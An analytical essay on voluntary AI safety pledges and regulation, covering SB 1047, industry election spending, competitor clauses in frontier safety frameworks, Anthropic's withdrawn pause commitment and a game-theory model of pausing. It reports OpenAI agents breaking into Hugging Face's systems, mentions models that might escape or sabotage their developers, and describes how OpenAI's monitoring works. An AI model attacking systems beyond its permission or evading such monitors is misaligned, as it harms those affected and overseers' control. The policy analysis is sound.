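The final version of California's AI safety bill passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* (Senator Scott Wiener's office). *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an "intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry" to defeat it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reported that Google thanked him.

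In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not give the companies' pledges as a reason. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" and wanted enforceable consequences for bad actors, which suggests he did not think voluntary promises were enough. Politicians don't always publish all their reasons, but ordinary lobbying explains the veto at least as well as the pledges do.

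Senator Scott Wiener called the companies' commitments "admirable" but "not enforceable" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. A year later he got a narrower law, SB 53, through the legislature, and Newsom signed it.

### Federal preemption and election money

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, along with relief from state laws it considered burdensome. Republicans in Congress sought to go further by banning state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Amodei had argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times* and called for a federal transparency standard.

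A company can support federal preemption of state AI laws without trying to avoid regulation. A strict federal law could replace weaker state ones, and a company that operates in all 50 states has a fair reason to want a single set of rules. But if Congress overrode state laws and put little in their place, voluntary charters would be most of what remained. A company's position on preemption is therefore little evidence of whether it wants to avoid regulation unless the company also says what federal rules it would accept.

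Meanwhile, AI developers, executives and investors donated over $180 million before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to groups that don't disclose their donors and to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The named donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

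These donors disagreed about regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest network, Leading the Future, is backed by OpenAI and a16z, Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. It describes the network's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. Its main opponent was Public First, which favours regulation. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's network in February 2026.

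Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analysed the two networks' campaign filings for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised the figures and attributed much of Leading the Future's funding to Brockman, an OpenAI executive, and to investors in the company. A donation from Brockman is not a decision by OpenAI, even if it serves OpenAI's interests.

| Spending | Amount |
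|---|---|
| Both networks in the primaries | $50.7 million |
| Part of that spent for or against Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future on general election races, to 26 October | $7.4 million |
| Cash still held across Leading the Future's network | $34 million |

Bores wrote New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. He lost his primary in June, but told The Intercept that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI". By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

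The groups opposed to regulation did poorly in the November elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it has an obvious interest in saying so, and Republicans in general did badly in the election.

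The spending suggests that some donors did not expect charters to keep regulation away by themselves. Signing a charter also indicates little about a company's politics. Anthropic and people close to OpenAI funded opposite sides of the regulation debate, and both companies signed the White House Accord before the votes were counted.

### What happened on 29 September 2026

On the day the White House Accord was signed, an attempt to pass a binding AI safety law failed in the Senate. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) also reported that a Republican had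 blocked the bill.

Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards, and would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected that this gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", and warned against legislating hastily. He was working on a separate bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

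The bill's prospects were already doubtful before the accord was signed, so the timing doesn't show that the accord killed it. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. None of the objections Roll Call attributed to Cruz relied on the accord.

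The next day, Cruz blocked another AI bill, this one by fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn. It would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The accord's four layers don't cover deepfakes, so Cruz was evidently willing to block AI bills without relying on a charter.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's response is the better evidence that the accord affected legislation. After the White House lunch, Johnson would not commit to any bill. Instead, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, Roll Call reported. We would expect this response from a legislator if the accord helped forestall regulation. But Johnson may already have been reluctant to legislate and found the accord a convenient thing to talk about.

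Some legislators were not reassured. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the same day for mandatory testing before release. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already been pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

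The causation may also run the other way, with the lack of regulation leading to the accord. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argued that governments may turn to voluntary agreements, as a weak substitute for law, because political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. This fits Washington in September 2026 quite well. The president opposed legislation, Congress was deadlocked, and a series of AI security incidents had alarmed the public. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, and Duball called the accord a "stopgap".

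If Lyon's account is right, the accord did the public little harm, because Congress wouldn't have passed a law anyway. It could do more harm if Congress became more willing to legislate, since members who didn't want to vote for a bill could cite the accord as a reason not to.

### Pledges as drafts for later law

Defenders of voluntary charters argue that these charters make legislation easier. Legislators who want to regulate a new technology often don't know which tests are useful or what a company can reasonably report. Voluntary practice gives them something to copy and evidence of what works.

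SB 53 is the best example of a voluntary practice becoming a legal requirement. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The leading developers had already been writing such documents voluntarily for about two years. Anthropic had recommended something similar in its letter on SB 1047. It wanted the law to require a safety process without dictating its contents, because methods for reducing risk were changing so quickly.

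Legislators sometimes ask for new pledges too. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to agree to slow down until safety research caught up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, proposes that third parties verify that companies keep to the agreement. The legislators stressed that the pact would not replace state, federal or international action. They wanted it because companies could act immediately, while governments were still catching up. Wiener and Bores had spent years fighting for binding rules, so they are unlikely to have asked for a pact if they thought it would undermine those rules.

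Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted that law had some role when they signed the White House Accord and the Paris Call in late 2026, but neither document commits them to supporting a particular bill.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 letters were more specific. Anthropic asked for transparency about safety practices, incentives such as stronger liability to make those practices effective, and as few other burdens as possible. It added that more prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. The two-year mark was August 2026. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, so a serious federal bill would remove its main objection to SB 1047.

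A voluntary pledge can provide a draft for a later law and still delay that law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reached a similar conclusion using a model of firms, activists and regulators, in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A two-year delay might be worth accepting for a better law in a slow-moving industry, but it looks worse for frontier AI, where several generations of models can appear in that time.

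### What evidence would separate the two accounts?

The most useful evidence would be how companies lobby on a bill that closely copies their pledge. Suppose Congress took up a bill that required the accord's four layers in every state and added a penalty for non-compliance. A company that signed the accord to help shape future law should support the bill or, at most, object to details, while one that signed to prevent regulation would look for reasons to oppose it. SB 1047 was not a clean test because companies could also object that it was a state bill and went beyond the 2023 commitments.

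How companies act once the threat of a law recedes would also help show why they signed. Those that signed to forestall a law would probably weaken their pledges or stop mentioning them, while those that wanted to develop good practice would probably keep refining their safety frameworks and publishing the results. But a company might also weaken a pledge because a rival has overtaken it, so a weaker pledge alone would not prove that the company had signed to forestall a law.

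Internal documents could provide more direct evidence. It would be hard to dismiss a board paper that recommended signing the accord because it would "take the pressure off" Congress, or one that budgeted for compliance with a future law based on the four layers. Lawsuits and congressional subpoenas sometimes uncover such documents.

Researchers could also repeat the packaging experiments with AI. They might show one group of voters the accord and another group nothing, then ask both about two bills, one codifying the four layers and one letting a federal board block a model's release. If the accord raised support for the first bill and lowered it for the second, both accounts would be partly right, and companies would have good reason to sign charters that require only what they would accept as law.

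## What do the written rules say when safety and competition conflict?

Until a law settles how developers should weigh safety against competition, they have only their own written promises to follow, and these vary widely. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to success. The Seoul signatories promised to halt any model they could not make safe enough, whatever their rivals did. Newer company frameworks contain competitor clauses, which make a safety commitment depend on what other developers do. Anthropic's clause is the most detailed, but Anthropic does not promise to delay a dangerous model in the hardest case, a close race with a careless rival.

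### Promises with no exception for careless rivals

The OpenAI Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that could outperform people at most work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

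This is an unusually generous promise to make to a competitor, but OpenAI decides whether a competitor qualifies. If Anthropic asked for help under the Charter, an OpenAI executive could reply that OpenAI was just as close to AGI, or that the two companies' values differed, and nothing in the Charter would prove the executive wrong. The promise also doesn't apply to a reckless company that is two years from AGI. OpenAI would presumably want to beat such a company, and the Charter lets it try.

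The Seoul promise applies no matter how a company's rivals behave. But because each company sets its own thresholds, it can write an exception for competition into them. For example, if its framework measures a model's danger against what rivals have already released, a rival's careless release could bring the company's own model back under the threshold. The company could then release a model it would otherwise have held back and still comply with the letter of its Seoul promise.

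### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would do so only if it rigorously confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

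Suppose OpenAI's framework calls for a filter that blocks 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model with a filter that blocks only 50%. OpenAI could then consider a weaker filter. A filter that blocked 60% would still be more protective than the rival's, so only the condition on overall risk would stop OpenAI from lowering its standard that far. OpenAI would judge for itself whether it met that condition, though it would have to announce the change. Critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks (Fortune, 2025).

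OpenAI may change or remove this clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 version.

Google DeepMind's clause was broader and did not attach conditions like OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

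Meta's definition of danger includes a comparison with rivals. Under its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic attacks. If a rival's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and Meta could argue that it fell below the threshold. OpenAI's clause requires the company to announce that it is lowering its requirements because of a rival, whereas Meta could reach a similar result through an ordinary risk assessment.

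### How Anthropic's pause commitment disappeared

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made a much stricter promise when it began in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

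The promise had an exception from the start, because the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception for a more ordinary situation. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

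Anthropic made the policy more flexible in other ways. In October 2024, it replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk of biological attack, which would come mainly from large numbers of outside users. That may be sound, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use.

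Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that dropped the general commitment to pause and instead separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, keeps this division.

Anthropic's own plans differ most clearly from its recommendations for the industry on AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, run ambitious security projects and test its models' alignment. Its recommendation for the industry is far more demanding, asking a developer to make a strong argument that neither thieves backed by leading states nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use its models to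 cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Some of Anthropic's own plans are still firm, such as its promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. But it is hard to see what would now trigger the Seoul promise at Anthropic, because crossing one of its current thresholds calls for more safeguards, and the company makes no general promise to stop if those safeguards fall short.

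Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet. On ambiguity, Anthropic explained that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

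Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, as an example of safeguards that one company could not put in place alone. RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

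In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

### What triggers Anthropic's promises about competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models.

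| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
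| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

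A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If developers normally used three times as much computing power each year and made their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain would be ninefold a year, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help.

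These promises leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and a rival are each a month away from a highly capable model, and the rival's safeguards are poor. Anthropic isn't in the lead, so it has no duty to delay on that ground. It also has no duty to match careful competitors, because one competitor is careless. The same would be true if four rivals were careful and one was not, or if Anthropic couldn't tell whether they all were. It might still have to adopt a cheap safeguard that another company had developed, but it wouldn't have to delay its model until the safeguard was ready.

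Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though it would have that freedom without any policy.

If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can normally approve the risk report themselves, but if the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve it. These extra requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use the competition argument quietly, but the decision stays within its own governance.

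These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, it meets half of the condition for being "in the lead". The other half is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, which would be hard to find with OpenAI and Google also at the frontier.

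### When does pausing alone make the world safer?

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to judge Anthropic's concern that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. Developers A and B have each built a model that fails a safety test, and each can release it now or pause for six months to fix it. An unfixed model adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a fixed one adds 1 point.

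The market is worth $12 billion in profit. The developers split it if they release at the same time, but if only one pauses, the other takes all of it. Each developer also counts every point of total risk as a $0.5 billion cost to itself. If both release now, each earns $6 billion and subtracts $5 billion for the 10 points of risk, which leaves $1 billion.

| | B pauses | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
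| A pauses | A: $5 billion; B: $5 billion; total risk: 2 points | A: −$3 billion; B: $9 billion; total risk: 6 points |
| A releases now | A: $9 billion; B: −$3 billion; total risk: 6 points | A: $1 billion; B: $1 billion; total risk: 10 points |

A is $4 billion better off if it releases now, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get $1 billion each, although they would have had $5 billion each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

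An unconditional promise to pause still makes the public safer here. If B is going to release its model anyway, a pause by A reduces the total risk from 10 points to 6. A loses $4 billion by keeping its promise, so it might not want to make one.

The result can change if the pause affects what B does. Suppose A is the more careful developer, so its unfixed model adds only 2 points of risk. While A pauses, B wins A's customers and investors and uses the money to rush out a second, stronger model that adds another 4 points. Without the pause, the total risk would have been 2 + 5 = 7 points. With the pause, A's fixed model adds 1 point and B's two models add 5 and 4, so the total rises to 10 even though A's own model is safer.

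When one developer pauses alone, total risk falls only if the pause reduces that developer's own risk by more than it increases the risk from its rivals. A pause therefore helps most when the developer's model is very dangerous and its rivals would act much the same either way, and least when the model needs only a small fix and a careless rival is ready to take the lead. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of how much rivals would speed up if Anthropic paused, so readers can't tell which case the company expects to face.

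Competitor clauses are easier to justify for misuse by customers than for models that may act against their developer's wishes. If B's model already helps people make a biological weapon, someone who wants that help can get it from B, so a pause by A may prevent little harm. This is the best argument for clauses like OpenAI's and Meta's. But if A's model might escape from A's own computers, B's carelessness doesn't reduce that danger.

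Automated AI research, the subject of Anthropic's main promises about competitors, raises both safety and competitive concerns. A developer's own models could sabotage its work, whatever its rivals do. But a developer that falls behind may find it very hard to catch up, because a rival's AI would be building the next generation of models.

### Why a conditional promise needs verification

A conditional promise could get both developers out of the dilemma. If A promises to pause for as long as B does, B can no longer count on making $9 billion by releasing first, because A would release too and each would get $1 billion. B would do better to pause and get $5 billion.

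This works only if A finds out in time, because B could pretend to pause, finish its model in secret and launch it before A could respond. If A has a probability *p* of catching B in time, B can expect 9(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 9 − 8*p*, billion dollars from cheating. That is more than $5 billion whenever *p* is below one half, so with these numbers A needs at least an even chance of catching B in time for the promise to work.

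A company that has to judge its rival from the outside also has a financial reason to assume the worst. A loses $3 billion if it trusts B and is wrong, but makes $9 billion if it wrongly accuses B of cheating and releases its model.

OpenAI and Anthropic treat unclear evidence in opposite ways. OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed before it relaxes its safeguards, so the stricter rules stay in place by default. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only when there is clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and without that evidence it is free to continue. OpenAI's clause is better designed on this point, although both companies assess the evidence themselves.

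Good evidence is hard to get even when a developer cooperates. In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. A rival trying to check whether it should pause would probably want some of the same information.

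The access did not remove the uncertainty either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reported that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling, from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold at the time. OpenAI or Google would have little chance of settling the question from public documents if METR could not settle it with that much access.

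As one solution, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that a developer that discovers dangerous capabilities should pause and other developers should be told. The others would then pause related work too, until adequate precautions are in place. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models and could assure each company that the others were keeping to the agreement, without revealing their trade secrets.

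Anthropic's policy similarly says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Anthropic's promises about competitors would be much stronger under such a system, because an outsider would supply the evidence those promises depend on.

### Was the pause commitment ever a constraint?

An obvious criticism of Anthropic's rewrite is that a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company. If a company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, it was never really constrained. The timing supports this criticism. Less than nine months after it published version 3.0, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated research threshold. The old policy required safeguards at a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration.

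But the old promise had real benefits, even though Anthropic later changed its policy. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests to meet the ASL-3 standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53 and for laws in New York and the European Union.

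However, they are not evidence that Anthropic would have paused, because by its own account it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. The promise led Anthropic to take affordable measures sooner, which is useful, but Anthropic withdrew it before the more expensive safeguards were required.

Anthropic's defenders can reasonably reply that a company that expects to break a promise in an emergency should tell people beforehand, so that governments don't rely on it. Anthropic also explained why it made the change and published the new text. This is a good defence of Anthropic's candour, but anyone who makes it accepts the critics' main point that a public promise by one company was not enough to guarantee a pause.

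Anthropic's business plan gives it a further reason to avoid such a guarantee. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, closely read the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz also described using AI to improve AI as the core of the business plan, and noted that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without doing so. A promise to pause at the automated research threshold would thus have interrupted the work Anthropic considered most important to its commercial survival.

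A month later, Anthropic made a small promise that did not depend on its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei himself had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

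Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the offer as inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now likened Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. But the promise is much easier to check than anything in Appendix A, because an evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could see whether its researchers had used the new model too soon, without knowing anything about OpenAI or Google.

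## What have companies done when a safety promise was costly?

Companies have sometimes kept a release date that conflicted with a safety promise and sometimes given it up. Google released a leading model in 2025 weeks before publishing the safety report it had promised, and OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed warnings about monitoring to release models on time. In 2026, however, OpenAI slowed down one model and shelved another, and Anthropic restricted a new model to selected organisations. Of these five decisions, only OpenAI's slowdown clearly followed a written threshold. Managers' judgement, legal worries or commercial interest could explain the others at least as well.

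### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, which normally describes how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed three promises that seemed to require one. Google had agreed under the White House commitments to publish reports on major releases that covered safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial test results. It had made similar promises under the G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and again in Seoul.

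Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said that the release was "experimental" and that the model card would come with the full production launch. But TIME reported that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had announced that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

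Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. It added details of specific safety tests on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The tests showed "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though Google judged these abilities not yet dangerous. The delay therefore probably did little direct harm, but only Google could have known that during those 34 days.

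In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from both houses signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests.

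Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute. It told TIME that it had also shared the model with outside experts, including the testing firm Apollo Research. But Google gave the institute access only after releasing the model, so the institute's tests could not have affected the decision to release it.

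Google's best defence is that none of the three promises, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, sets a deadline, so a late report would still fulfil them. This defence is rather weak, because a safety report loses much of its value if people can't read it before they rely on the model.

Google could have kept its promise fairly easily. It said it had already run the tests, so it needed only to write them up sooner or hold the model back for about five weeks. But a five-week delay matters to a company that has just taken the lead. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and dominant had grown. Political pressure for safety had also weakened, since Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. Google got bad publicity for publishing the results late, but it wasn't fined.

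OpenAI made a similar argument about labels that spring. Nolan reported that it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had a reasonable case, since its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Still, in both disputes the company chose the label that exempted its model from the promise.

### OpenAI's answer to its own staff

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Reporters saw the warning emails, but the claim that OpenAI added no further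 security measures comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

OpenAI's reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company takes every safety report seriously, gives staff channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its security work faster, and said it had slowed some of its research. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most day-to-day security decisions. It is unclear whether either answered the emails.

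OpenAI's later account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), partly supports the two employees. The company said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it "considered the highest-risk", namely models in internal use and its most advanced training runs. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools, such as a web browser or a command line.

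It is harder to say which promise the executives broke. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before deploying it. The framework requires such safeguards during development as well only if the model reaches the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, as High. The framework's main rules therefore probably did not require the monitoring that the employees wanted, which left the executives free to treat it as a scheduling decision.

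OpenAI had saved considerable computing power by monitoring less before the attack. Afterwards, it introduced much wider monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, or about $20 more for every $100 spent running a monitored model. The attack also forced OpenAI to pause and rebuild much of its research environment, which it said brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

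The executives made this trade-off, which looks terrible in hindsight, without knowing how it would turn out. Large companies receive many internal warnings, and newspapers have little reason to write about those that come to nothing. Better monitoring also might not have stopped the attack. But the two emails were not isolated. Five people said that staff had raised security concerns even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

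### The threshold that slowed Astra

OpenAI made a very different decision on 7 August 2026. It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal.

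OpenAI paused all internal work with its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. The company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI was also slowing its research more widely that summer. It reported on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Under the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page OpenAI's staff,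 who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

This case is the best evidence among the five that a written promise can change what a company does. The danger and the required response were in the framework years before Astra existed. OpenAI acted while the evidence was still uncertain, and confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold only on 1 September. Managers who wanted to avoid the cost could have spent the weeks before that asking for more tests.

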